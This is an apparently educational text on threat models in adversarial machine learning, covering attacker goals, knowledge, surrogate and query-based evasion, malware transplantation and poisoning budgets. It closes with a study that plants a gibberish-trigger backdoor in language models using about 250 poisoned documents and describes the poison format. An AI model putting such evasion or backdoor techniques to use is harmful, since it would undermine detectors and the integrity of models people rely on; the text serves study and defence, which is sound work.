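Many papers on neural networks use "targeted" for what Biggio and Roli call error-specific. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, list four goals for someone who manipulates a network's inputs:

- Confidence reduction makes the network less sure of its answer.
- Misclassification produces any wrong class.
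- Targeted misclassification produces an input that the network assigns to a chosen class, such as a set of speckles that it reads as a digit.
- Source/target misclassification changes a particular input so that the network assigns it to a chosen class, as when a few added speckles turn one digit into another.

Here "targeted" refers to the output that the attacker wants. Biggio and Roli use it to refer to the samples, users or services that the attacker singles out. An attack can be targeted in either sense without being targeted in the other, as the lock example shows.

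| | Any wrong answer will do (error-generic) | One wrong answer is needed (error-specific) |
|---|---|---|
| Particular faces (targeted, for Biggio and Roli) | The lock fails to recognise the director | The lock takes one intruder for the director |
| Any face (indiscriminate) | The lock confuses people at random | The lock takes everyone for the director |

Suppose a supplier tries to make the lock mistake one person for another, chosen in advance, and fails every time. He advertises that it "resists targeted attacks", which is correct in the sense used by Papernot and colleagues. The director knows the term from Biggio and Roli, so she concludes that nobody can single her out. But the supplier never tested whether someone could keep her out of her office by making the lock give some answer other than her name, which a vandal might do by putting a patterned sticker on the camera lens.

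The untested error-generic attack is also no harder than the tested error-specific one, because any change that produces the chosen wrong answer also produces a wrong answer. A lock that withstands every error-generic attack within given limits therefore withstands every error-specific attack within those limits. The supplier tested only error-specific attacks, which does not show that the lock withstands error-generic ones.

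In footnotes, Muñoz-González and colleagues, and later Biggio and Roli, reject this use of "targeted" because it conflicts with the meaning in earlier papers. Other researchers have kept it. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) uses "targeted misclassification" for making a detector assign a file from one malware family to another that the attacker chooses. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses "source-target" and "targeted" for the same kind of attack. Cinà and colleagues, whose co-authors include Biggio and Roli, instead write "sample-specific" and "error-specific". These terms are safer because each makes clear what is specific.

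The list by Papernot and colleagues also includes reducing the network's confidence, a goal that error specificity doesn't cover. If the lock refers doubtful cases to a guard who waves most people through, the intruder only has to lower that confidence and doesn't need the network to make an error.

### Turning a goal into a formula

To simulate an attack, the designer needs the goal in a form that a computer can work with. Biggio and colleagues express it as an objective function, a formula that scores each possible attack by how well it serves the attacker. In the notation of *Wild Patterns*, the attacker starts with samples D_c, may change them only within the limits Φ(D_c), and has knowledge θ of the system. The best attack D*_c is the permitted change with the highest score A:

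D*_c ∈ arg max over D′_c in Φ(D_c) of A(D′_c, θ).

For evasion, A compares the network's scores for the different classes. Let f_l(x′) be its score for class l on the altered input x′, and let k be the true class. The error-generic objective is

A = max over l ≠ k of f_l(x′) − f_k(x′),

the lead of the best wrong class over the right one. Suppose the intruder's undisguised face scores 5 for "stranger", 3 for an employee called Bob and 1 for the director, with everyone else lower. A is then 3 − 5 = −2, and the lock gives the right answer. A disguise that raises A above zero opens the front door.

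For an error-specific attack, k stands for the class the attacker wants, and the sign changes:

A = f_k(x′) − max over l ≠ k of f_l(x′).

If the intruder wants to pass as the director, A starts at 1 − 5 = −4, so she has a wider gap to close. The best disguise may also be quite different, because it has to make her resemble the director instead of Bob.

For poisoning, the attacker scores the model that results from training on the poisoned data. Call its weights ŵ. An attacker on availability wants the loss on clean validation data to be as high as possible, so

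A = L(D_val, ŵ).

For an error-specific attack, Muñoz-González and colleagues take the same validation data but replace the labels with the answers that the attacker would like, giving a set D′_val. The objective becomes

A = −L(D′_val, ŵ),

so the attacker does best when the poisoned model agrees with the altered labels.

The choice of labels determines whether this is an attack on integrity or availability. Suppose the validation data contain 990 photographs of employees and ten of the intruder. The attacker relabels the ten as "director" and leaves the other labels unchanged. If the poisoned model began to confuse employees, its predictions would no longer match their labels, and A would fall. A is therefore higher when the lock keeps working for everyone else, as Biggio and Roli require of an integrity violation. If the attacker also gave the employees' photographs wrong labels, the same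 formula would describe an attack on availability.

A privacy goal may combine two aims. For example, an attacker may want to reconstruct a face accurately but with few queries. A designer who expresses both aims in a single formula has to decide how much accuracy the attacker would give up to make one fewer query.

### Attackers with mixed or changing goals

The 2014 framework paper assumes that the attacker acts rationally to attain a given goal. This assumption suits a worst-case estimate of the damage, but the estimate is useful only if the objective function A measures what real attackers want.

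An attacker may cause one type of violation to achieve another. Huang and colleagues point out that if a poisoned spam filter blocks enough legitimate mail, the user is likely to switch it off and see the spammer's advertisements. The attack violates availability, but the spammer's goal is the same as in evasion. A dishonest merchant could use the same attack to stop a competitor from receiving orders, but unlike the spammer, he needs the user to keep the filter on. A designer who assumed that spammers only try to get individual messages past the filter might never simulate this attack.

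The type of violation can also depend on which system the designer has in mind. Huang and colleagues studied a detector that learns the normal patterns of traffic across a network to spot denial-of-service attacks. The simulated attacker added traffic along the route he planned to flood later, so the detector learned to accept large swings there. This violated the detector's integrity, since it missed the later flood, but the flood itself attacked the network's availability. Barreno and colleagues had anticipated this confusion in 2006 by reserving "attack" for actions against the learning system and "intrusion" for actions against the computers it protects.

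In one version of the experiment, the attacker increased the extra traffic every week. Growth of 5% or 15% a week made the detector miss many more floods within a few weeks, while growth of 1% took much longer but was less conspicuous. The attacker therefore has to trade speed against stealth, and an objective that counts only missed floods omits this trade-off.

Real attackers may also settle for less than the best attack. Lowd and Meek studied how many trial messages a spammer must send to find one that evades the filter and is nearly as good for him as the original. Huang and colleagues object that real spammers will accept any message that is good enough. A proof that finding a nearly ideal message takes an impractical number of trials therefore doesn't rule out easy evasion by a less demanding spammer. In another respect, the spammer's task is harder in practice than in the theory, where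 he can choose feature values directly. He has to write an actual email that produces those values, and such an email may not exist.

In the 2010 paper, Barreno and colleagues assume for simplicity that any cost to the defender brings the attacker a similar benefit. They say that their arguments extend to other costs, and their spam example shows why other costs might be needed. A heavily disguised advertisement that reaches the inbox still annoys its recipient but may sell less, so the spammer's profit can fall while the defender's problem remains.

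An attacker's immediate goal can change during an attack. Biggio and Roli note that attackers with limited knowledge can use privacy attacks to learn more about a classifier. The intruder, for instance, might steal a copy of the lock's network before designing her disguise. The designer would need a threat model for each stage, and the second would start from the knowledge she gained in the first.

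## What the attacker knows

Biggio and Roli's framework describes the attacker's knowledge separately from the goal, because attackers with the same goal can know different amounts about the system. Two intruders may both want to get past a face-recognition lock, but one who has copied its neural network can prepare a much better disguise than one who has only seen the camera from the street. In the objective function A(D′_c, θ), θ represents the attacker's knowledge, which the designer must specify before simulating any attack.

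### The components of θ

Biggio and Roli write θ = (D, X, f, w):

- D is the training data, such as the photographs from which the lock learned to recognise its 50 employees.
- X is the feature set, such as the vocabulary words of a spam filter. For an image classifier the features are usually just the pixels.
- f is the learning algorithm, together with the objective that it minimises in training.
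- w stands for the trained parameters and for settings that the designer picks, like γ in the intrusion detector.

An attacker who has the training data D, the feature set X and the learning algorithm f can train her own model and get parameters close to w. If she has X, f and w, she can plan an evasion attack without D, because she can compute the gradient from the trained model. To poison the system, she needs D or similar data, because she has to predict what the system will learn when it next retrains.

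In 2014, Biggio and colleagues included a fifth item in the list, the feedback that the attacker gets from the classifier, such as the labels it assigns to trial inputs. *Wild Patterns* mentions feedback only when describing particular settings, as a way to label data or refine an attack. Two intruders can therefore have the same θ even if one can submit photographs to the lock all night and see a score for every employee, while the other gets only one try.

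That difference can matter more than anything in the four-part list. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, compare error-specific attacks that may send the target up to 10,000 queries. The best attack that saw only the predicted label succeeded about 20% of the time, whereas attacks that saw a score for every class almost always succeeded. A designer who makes the lock return a name without scores has taken something valuable away from the attacker, and θ has no symbol for it. (Some systems show their users no output at all.)

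### From perfect to "zero" knowledge

Biggio and Roli name four settings. A hat over a symbol marks the attacker's own substitute for the real thing.

| Setting | θ | What the attacker has |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge (PK), white-box | (D, X, f, w) | Everything |
| Limited knowledge with surrogate data (LK-SD), gray-box | (D̂, X, f, ŵ) | The features, the algorithm and similar data, from which she estimates the parameters |
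| Limited knowledge with surrogate learners (LK-SL), gray-box | (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ) | The features and similar data, with another algorithm standing in for the real one |
| Zero knowledge (ZK), black-box | (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ) | A substitute for each of the four |

The simulated spammer who knew every weight in the filter had perfect knowledge. The attacker who shuffled packets to poison the intrusion detector had limited knowledge, because he knew X and f but not D or w. The LK-SL setting also covers an attacker who knows the algorithm but can't easily optimise against it. For example, a random forest takes a vote among many decision trees, so its output changes in jumps and has no gradient to follow. The attacker may prefer to attack a smoother model and try the result on the forest.

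The last row contains hats, although the name "zero knowledge" suggests it should be blank. Biggio and Roli consider the name a misnomer, because an attacker who knew nothing could not begin an attack. She knows what the system is for, as any user does, and she must have some idea which changes to an input will affect it. Suppose a malware detector runs each program and watches its behaviour. Adding code that never executes will not change the detector's decision, so she has to know, or find out, that the features describe behaviour. With images she knows more, since the features are the pixels. She can also infer the kind of training data from the task, since a network that tells animals apart must have learned from pictures of animals.

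Rough knowledge may not be enough to mount an attack. An attacker may know that a detector watches programs run without knowing which behaviours it counts. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report*, point out that a commercial malware detector may combine features that anyone could guess with undisclosed ones, such as a file's reputation score. The symbol D̂, which stands for the attacker's surrogate data, also covers very different cases. Suya and colleagues grade an attacker's data by whether they overlap with the target's training data completely, partly or not at all, and by whether she has enough to train a decent model. An attacker with a million photographs from the same source and one with a handful of unrelated pictures can both count as having "zero knowledge".

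### Training a surrogate model

An attacker builds and uses a surrogate model in five steps:

1. She collects inputs of the kind that the target handles.
2. She labels them, either from her own knowledge or by sending them to the target and recording its answers.
3. She trains a model on the labelled inputs, which gives her ŵ.
4. She prepares an attack on this model. Since she has all its parameters, she can use any white-box method, including following the gradient.
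5. She submits the result to the target.

An attack that also works on the target is said to transfer. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, distinguish three measures of a surrogate. Accuracy is the share of test inputs that it labels correctly. Fidelity is the share on which it agrees with the target, right or wrong:

fidelity = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[f̂(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)],

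where f̂(xᵢ) is the surrogate's answer, f(xᵢ) is the target's, and the bracket counts 1 when they match. Transferability is the share of attacks made against the surrogate that fool the target too. If the lock habitually takes Bob for the director, a surrogate that repeats the mistake gains fidelity and loses accuracy. The intruder cares mainly about transferability. Suya and colleagues argue that this makes her job easier than a thief's, because her copy only has to share the target's weak spots.

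The toy spam filter shows why attacks transfer. Its weights are 2 for "cheap", 3 for "pills", −2 for "meeting" and −1.5 for "attached", with a constant of −1. A spammer who can't see these weights trains his own filter on his own mail and gets 1, 3, −1 and −3, with the same constant. The two sets of weights have the same signs because both filters learned from mail in which spammers sell pills and colleagues arrange meetings. Disguising a spam word or adding a legitimate one therefore lowers the score in both filters.

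The size of the drop in score is less predictable. The message "cheap pills" scores 3 on the spammer's filter. If he writes "che4p" instead and adds "attached", the score falls to −1 and the message passes. On the real filter, the same changes lower the score from 4 to 0.5, so the message still counts as spam. He has to keep changing the message after it passes his own filter. Adding "meeting" lowers the score to −2 on his filter and −1.5 on the real one, and the message passes both.

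Neural networks behave similarly. When Suya and colleagues ran error-specific attacks on an image classifier, the attacks fooled the attacker's own models almost immediately, while success against the target was still low. Running one method longer raised its success rate against the target from under 20% to nearly 80%. But against a network trained to resist attacks, success peaked after about ten steps even though the attack kept improving as measured on the attacker's own models, so she can't tell from them when to stop.

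Biggio and Roli trace the first transfer experiment to their group's early work on gradient attacks, in which the surrogate used the same algorithm as the target but different training data. Later researchers showed that attacks also transfer between different algorithms.

### Attacking through queries

Feedback can also replace the surrogate altogether. If the lock returns scores, the intruder can change one pixel of her photograph slightly, see how the director's score moves, and repeat this for every pixel. For pixel i and a small change h, the estimated slope is

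[score(x + h·eᵢ) − score(x)] / h,

where eᵢ means "this pixel and no other". The estimates together approximate the gradient that a white-box attacker would compute. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so one full estimate takes over a quarter of a million queries. Newer methods save queries by changing many pixels at once in random directions. Others don't estimate a gradient at all, and simply try random changes and keep those that help.

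If the lock returns only a name, small changes to the intruder's own photograph usually don't change that name. She can instead start with a photograph that the lock already accepts as the director and alter it step by step towards her own face, undoing any step that changes the answer.

Suya and colleagues combined surrogates with queries. They first prepared attacks on four surrogate models, then used queries only for the images on which those attacks had failed to transfer. The combination always succeeded and needed 117 queries on average, compared with 2,317 for the same query method without surrogates.

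### What each component was worth against PDFrate

In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov attacked PDFrate, a public website that scored PDF files for signs of malware, adding one component of the attacker's knowledge at a time. PDFrate used a random forest of 1,000 trees, and its score was the percentage of trees that voted "malicious". It used 202 features, and a technical report described 135 of them. The researchers could set 35 features freely and increase another 33. They did this by inserting text into a part of the file that PDF readers skip but PDFrate read, so the malware still worked.

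Every simulated attacker knew these features. Some also knew the algorithm, had the training data, or both. Those without the training data used about 10,000 files the researchers had gathered from other sources. Those without the algorithm trained a support vector machine instead.

The researchers tried two attacks. In the mimicry attack, they copied the modifiable feature values of a harmless file into a malicious one, repeated this with 30 harmless files, and submitted the version that did best on the attacker's local model. In the gradient attack, they followed the gradient of the support vector machine, with an added term that favoured regions where harmless files are common. They couldn't use the gradient attack on the random forest.

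Before the attacks, PDFrate gave 97 of the 100 malicious test files a score of 100%. When the attacker knew only the features, mimicry lowered the median score to about 42% and the gradient attack lowered it to about 33%. An attacker who knew the features and the algorithm lowered it to 37% with mimicry, and one who knew the features and the training data lowered it to 29% with the gradient attack. When the attacker knew all three, mimicry lowered the median to 28%, only five or six points below the gradient attack's result with the features alone.

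The surrogate used in that less demanding attack classified only 61% of PDFrate's training files correctly. Šrndić and Laskov suggest that such attacks work because different learning methods learn the same general statistical properties of the data.

The training data helped the attacker predict the outcome. Without the data, her local forest gave the altered files a median score of 18%, while PDFrate gave them 37%. With the data, the scores were 29% and 28%, respectively. She could do all her testing in private and submit only the finished file.

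Šrndić and Laskov conclude that knowing the features matters most to an attacker, followed by knowing the training data. Their experiment supports the claim about training data better than the claim about features, because they never tested an attacker who lacked the features. PDFrate was also an unusually open target. They attacked the one model of its three that was trained on a public collection of files and was not retrained.

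### The argument over worst-case assumptions

Suciu and colleagues tested attackers who couldn't see all of the target's features. They used an error-specific attack on a small neural network that reads handwritten digits, and it succeeded 80% of the time with perfect knowledge. Then they cropped the edges of the attacker's images, hiding about a third or two thirds of the pixels while she trained her surrogate and planned her changes. Most attacks still worked on the surrogate, but very few worked on the target. In another test, the attacker had only some of the target's training data, and success fell to 19%. An earlier study of the same method had reported over 80% with a surrogate. Suciu and colleagues attribute the difference to how that study generated its training data, which made the surrogate unusually similar to the target.

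They take this as evidence that white-box tests misstate the risk. Most security products run on proprietary models, and their makers often keep the features secret, the restriction that hurt the attacker most. A designer who tests only against an attacker who knows everything might reject a filter that no real spammer could beat, or never discover how much protection hiding a few features provides. Suciu and colleagues propose the FAIL model to describe weaker attackers. The name stands for features, algorithms, instances (the training examples) and leverage. Leverage is the set of features the attacker can modify, which Biggio and Roli treat as part of her capability.

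Biggio and Roli want the white-box test because it puts an upper bound on the damage, since an attacker who knows more can do whatever one who knows less can do. The bound still holds if information leaks. In the digit experiment, by contrast, the drop from 80% to 19% lasts only as long as the training data stay private. If an employee sells the data, the attacker recovers much of what she lost, even though the model is unchanged. An attacker with query access may not need the leaked data, since she can train a surrogate on the target's outputs. This can take many queries. Suya and colleagues cite a method that starts without any data and needs at least 4 million queries for a classifier of small images.

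However, the bound is only as good as the simulated attack. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference, all claimed to be robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on forms of gradient masking, and attacks designed to get around it broke six of these completely and one partly.

One of the seven, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under their white-box attack, but images prepared on a different model lowered accuracy to 67%. An attacker with less knowledge did more damage, which can't happen if the white-box attack finds the worst case. Athalye and colleagues treat such a reversal as a warning sign, and their own attack reduced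 accuracy to 30%.

The objection from Suciu and colleagues is a good reason to add tests of weaker attackers, but not to drop the test of the strongest. A designer who starts with a sound white-box test and then removes one component of the attacker's knowledge at a time learns how much of the protection depends on keeping each component secret. In the digit experiment, 61 percentage points depended on keeping part of the training data private. Whether to rely on that depends on how likely the data is to stay private, and Biggio and colleagues advise realistic and minimal assumptions about what can stay hidden.

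### Listing the secrets

Labels like "black-box" make such judgements harder to check. Suciu and colleagues found that one paper's "black-box" attacker knew all the features, while another's had only the raw data. The best-informed attacker of PDFrate is just as hard to label, because her knowledge matches none of the four settings in *Wild Patterns*. She had the real training data and the right algorithm, but only some of the features and none of the actual trees.

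Athalye and colleagues decline to define the colours yet again. They recommend stating which of these the attacker knows or can use:

- the model's architecture and its weights
- the training algorithm and the training data
- any randomness in the system at test time, either the actual random values or just their distribution
- queries to the model, and whether the answers contain scores or only the top label

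This list restores feedback as a separate item and adds randomness, which θ leaves out. Athalye and colleagues also say that a convincing threat model should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm and send queries. By that standard, testing a defence only in the LK-SL or zero-knowledge setting is inadequate.

An unlisted assumption can also make a new attack look better than it is. Tashiro and co-workers compared their method, which used four surrogate models, with an older one that used none. Their method needed 1,242 queries on average, and the older one needed 2,317. When Suya and colleagues gave the older method the same four surrogates, it needed only 117. They did this to show that much of the apparent progress came from giving one attacker more knowledge than the other.

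Researchers still often don't state these assumptions. Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers through queries and found that only a small minority stated a threat model. In some of those papers, the experiments didn't follow the stated model. For most papers, Oliynyk and colleagues had to work out from the experimental setup what the attacker was supposed to know.

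Researchers have hardly studied some realistic attackers. Suya and colleagues found no attack designed for someone with plenty of data that only partly resemble the target's, although anyone who can download pictures is in that position. They found only one designed for a service that returns scores for its few most likely answers, as many commercial services do. According to Oliynyk and colleagues, research on copying other kinds of model, including large language models, is still scattered. Šrndić and Laskov, Suciu and colleagues, and Suya and colleagues measured their success rates on a PDF detector or on image classifiers built before 2024, so those rates are a weak guide to how often such attacks would work on the models that companies offer in 2026.

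## What the attacker can change

In Biggio and Roli's threat model, the attacker's capability consists of her influence, which is the kind of data she can alter, and the manipulation constraints Φ, which limit how she can alter it. For example, an intruder who has copied the neural network of a face-recognition lock can compute which pixels of her photograph to change, but at the door she can change them only by altering her face, her clothes or the light.

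### Influence and the four items of 2014

The Berkeley distinction called influence separates causative attackers, who can alter training data, from exploratory attackers, who can't. In their 2014 framework paper, Biggio and colleagues ask the designer to specify the attack's influence along with its effect on class proportions, the number and kind of samples the attacker controls in each class, and which features she can change and by how much.

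| Item | Spam filter | Intrusion detector |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Exploratory | Causative |
| Class proportions | Unchanged | Attack packets make up as much as half of the training data |
| Samples | Every spam message in the test data, but no legitimate mail | The packets that the attacker adds to the training data |
| Features | Any word, up to n_max words per message | Byte frequencies, copied from real intrusions |

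*Wild Patterns* keeps influence and describes everything else through Φ, so class proportions are easy to overlook. They can matter even if the attacker alters no messages. A filter that misses 1% of spam lets through 10 of 1,000 spam messages and 100 of 10,000, so a spammer can reach more people by sending more.

Once the designer has filled in the four items for the spam filter, the spammer's best attack is easy to find. The spammer ranks the vocabulary by absolute weight. Working down the list, he disguises positive-weight words that his message contains and adds negative-weight words that it lacks, until he has made n_max changes. In the toy filter, "cheap pills" starts with a score of 4. Disguising "pills" lowers it to 1, and then disguising "cheap" or adding "meeting" lowers it to −1. The filter therefore stops this message if n_max is 1 but not if it is 2.

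### Distance limits for images

For images, Φ usually limits the distance between the original image x and the altered image x′, so that d(x, x′) ≤ d_max. Researchers measure this distance in several ways. For example, an image might have three pixels with brightness values of 100, 150 and 200, on a scale from 0 to 255. One attacker adds 10 to every pixel, and another adds 30 to the last pixel only.

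| Distance | How to compute it | Changes of 10, 10, 10 | Changes of 0, 0, 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | Add up the sizes of the changes | 30 | 30 |
| ℓ2 | Square the changes, add them up and take the square root | About 17.3 | 30 |
| ℓ∞ | Take the largest change | 10 | 30 |

An ℓ1 limit of 30 allows both attacks, while an ℓ∞ limit of 10 allows only the first.

The limit also determines what the best attack looks like. Suppose the score for the correct class falls by 1, 2 and 4 points for each unit of brightness added to the first, second and third pixels. Under an ℓ1 limit of 30, the attacker does best to add all 30 units to the third pixel, which lowers the score by 120. Under an ℓ∞ limit of 10, changing one pixel doesn't reduce how much she can change the others, so she adds 10 to each and lowers the score by 70. Under an ℓ2 limit of 17.3, she does best to add about 3.8, 7.6 and 15.1, which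 lowers the score by about 79. Biggio and Roli describe the effect in full-sized images, where ℓ1 attacks scatter a few conspicuous specks, while ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks spread a faint blur over the whole picture.

A second limit, the box constraint, sets a lowest and highest value for each pixel. If the third pixel had started at 240, the attacker could have added only 15 to it. Under the ℓ1 limit she would have put the other 15 into the second pixel, and the score would have fallen by 90 instead of 120. The designer can also freeze a pixel by setting both bounds to its original value, for example to let a simulated attacker change the pixels of a road sign but not those of the street behind it.

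### Malware, text and network traffic

Deleting the wrong instruction may break a program, so researchers often assume that a malware author can add code but never remove any. If the features count certain instructions, those counts can then only rise. This kind of constraint can determine whether an attack is possible. If the spammer could only add words to "cheap pills", the two legitimate words in the toy vocabulary would lower the score from 4 to 0.5, and the filter would still block the message, though a real vocabulary would give him many more words to add.

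For text, the usual limit is the number of altered words. Biggio and Roli explain that early attacks on spam filters changed the words with the largest weights first, to keep changes few and the message readable. But the count is only a rough guide to readability, because it treats a disguised "pills" and an added "meeting" as one change each, although only the first makes the offer harder to read.

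Network traffic has more complicated constraints. A draft paper, *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026), collects them. Some features can take only a few values. A flag is 0 or 1, and some protocol numbers have no meaning. Other features depend on each other, so an attacker can't make a connection last longer while shortening the gaps between packets in both directions. The attacked computer determines the size and timing of its own replies, so the attacker has little control over those features. A packet with a false length in its header does no harm, because the receiving computer discards it.

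These constraints can help the designer. elShehaby and Matrawy describe an earlier defence by elShehaby and co-workers that scores each feature by how easily an attacker could change it through real packets. The detector then uses only the features that are hard to change.

### Feature vectors without a file

Many simulated attacks change the feature vector directly and never produce a file or packet. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) distinguish the feature space, which contains the vectors, from the problem space, which contains the actual programs, emails or pictures. A feature mapping φ turns an object z into a vector x = φ(z). An attacker who has found a vector that fools the model must still find an object that maps to it, and for software there is usually no formula for doing so.

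A feature vector chosen by an attack may not correspond to any real object. Suppose an intrusion detector records the number of packets in a connection, the total number of bytes and the mean packet length. An attack that adjusts the three numbers separately might produce 10 packets, 1,000 bytes and a mean of 500 bytes. The detector may score this vector as harmless, but no connection can have these features, because 10 packets with a mean of 500 bytes contain 5,000 bytes. Digital images largely avoid the problem, because any set of pixel values from 0 to 255 is an image.

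Pierazzi and colleagues want anyone who designs a problem-space attack to state four constraints:

- **Available transformations** are the edits that the attacker can make automatically, such as adding code.
- **Preserved semantics** covers what the object must still do. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so the attacker checks this with a set of tests.
- **Plausibility** means that the object must look genuine to a person who inspects it. Researchers often need human judges to assess this.
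- **Robustness to preprocessing** means that the attack must survive routine cleaning, such as image compression or the removal of code that never runs.

The attack on PDFrate shows why the last condition matters. If PDFrate had first discarded everything a PDF reader skips, the inserted text would have had no effect.

In formal terms, the attacker looks for a sequence of edits T that meets all four constraints and makes

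f_t(φ(T(z)))

as low as possible. Here f_t is the lead of the best competing class over the class t that the attacker wants, so the attack succeeds when the value is below zero. The vector she ends up with is

φ(T(z)) = x + δ* + η,

where δ* is the change she would have liked to make and η contains the side effects of making it in a real object. For example, a program that calls a new function also needs valid inputs for that function and the libraries it depends on, and these may alter other features. The side effects can push the score either way, and the same added code can have different side effects in different programs. The attacker therefore has to build the program and test it.

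Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack exists only if an attack exists in the feature space, within the limits that the four constraints imply. The converse requires that the attacker be able to produce every permitted feature change by editing the object. A designer can therefore rule out real attacks by showing that no permitted feature vector fools the model, provided that the limits permit everything a real attacker could do. If some vector does fool it, the designer still has to check whether anyone could build the corresponding file.

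Pierazzi and colleagues modified Android malware to evade DREBIN, a linear malware detector that checks whether an app contains certain permissions, web addresses and other components. Their software chooses a feature that DREBIN associates with harmless apps and finds code that produces this feature in a harmless app. It copies that code into the malware, along with the functions the code calls and the statements that prepare its inputs. It deletes nothing from the malware, so the malware keeps working. An earlier attack only added entries to the file that lists an app's permissions, and a check for unused permissions could have undone it.

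The experiments used 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018 and assumed an attacker with perfect knowledge. Apps with transplanted code evaded both DREBIN and a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly over the features. Producing one evasive app took a few minutes on average. The difficulty of turning feature vectors back into files therefore did not protect this detector.

### The objection to small changes

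The limits on malware come from what malware has to do. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue that the usual limits on images have a weaker justification. They found that well over fifty papers on defences followed much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random image from the data set and may move it only a small ℓp distance. Many of these papers described the limit as a way to keep people from noticing the change. The researchers then looked for real systems whose attackers face such a restriction, and grouped their findings by what the attacker may submit.

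| Attacker's options | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, with changes that nobody can detect | None that they found compelling |
| A given input, with any changes that preserve its content | A pirated stream of a boxing match that must get past a copyright filter |
| Any input that looks genuine to a person | A disguise that must fool cameras looking for banned visitors, while guards watch for odd behaviour |
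| Any input with a certain content or function | Spam and malware |
| Any input at all | A face shown to a stolen phone to unlock it |

Attackers may prefer subtle changes, which can take longer to discover, but they can fall back on obvious ones. People who watch a pirated boxing match don't mind if the picture is visibly cropped. An intruder trying to fool a face-recognition lock has no reason to make her disguise resemble her own face, since nobody will compare the two.

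Even when an attacker wants to escape notice, ℓp distances are a poor measure of how different two pictures look to people. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, but it changes nearly every pixel near an edge, so the distance is large. Two altered pictures can be at the same ℓ2 distance from the original even though one looks almost unchanged and the other looks plainly damaged.

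Attackers may also have easier methods than making small changes. Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking over a stop sign is easier than subtly altering it to deceive self-driving cars, an example that papers on small changes often use. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because signs blow down. An attacker can also submit unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong. Several of the defences that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed increased the error rate on unaltered pictures, which makes this attack easier.

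Gilmer and colleagues tested one of the strongest defences of the time, a network that reads handwritten digits. Nobody had yet broken it with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. When Gilmer and colleagues changed only the background, by as much as they liked, the digits remained easy to read but the network got every one wrong. In another test they drew a straight line at random across each picture, and needed a median of six tries to cause an error.

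Biggio and Roli note that the 2014 work on neural networks used small changes to study how sensitive the networks were, so these changes were arguably never meant to describe an attacker. They call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. To test security, they recommend a security evaluation curve, which shows how accuracy falls as the allowed change grows and the attacker does as much damage as she can at each size. The designer can then state how far accuracy falls for changes up to a given size, without claiming that attackers will stop there.

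Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the critique, had helped to introduce these distance limits. He and his earlier co-authors intended them as a toy problem that was easy to score. If a small change never alters what a picture shows, a computer can assign the correct label to millions of altered pictures without human help. They hoped that solutions would carry over to other kinds of attack, but by 2018 the best ones did not seem to. In a footnote, Goodfellow maintains that studying small changes can still be useful basic research with later benefits for security.

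He also disagrees with his co-authors about how to weigh ordinary errors against errors under attack. He thinks a designer should estimate how often attackers will be present, and he cites a comparison in which one defended network was worth its lower accuracy on ordinary inputs only if attackers using the tested method were present at least 7.1% of the time.

The reply justifies using small-change tests to measure a model, but it doesn't justify the security claims that many papers based on them. The digit network withstood changes of 0.3 per pixel but failed against a random line, so the first result was no evidence that it would withstand the second attack. To find out whether a product is secure, its designer has to derive Φ from what its attackers need, as the malware researchers do.

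### Poisoning budgets

For poisoning, the main limit is how much training data the attacker controls, which researchers have usually expressed as a share. Nelson and colleagues let their spammer control 1% of the training messages, and Biggio and Roli describe poisoning as injecting a small fraction of samples. For a filter that learns from 10,000 messages, 1% is only 100 messages.

Large language models are neural networks that learn to continue text from enormous collections of documents. Larger models train on more text, so an attacker who needs a fixed share of it has to supply more. An earlier study of poisoned language models assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the training text. For a model that trains on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), this is 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. If attackers did need a fixed share, large models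 would be safer simply because of their size.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption by fixing the number of poisoned documents instead. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and several universities, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text at random and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

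The poison planted a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. To test a model, the researchers gave it 300 openings of ordinary documents, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of its continuations. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

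With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model on its standard amount of text and only 0.00016% for the largest, yet the attack worked about as well on both.

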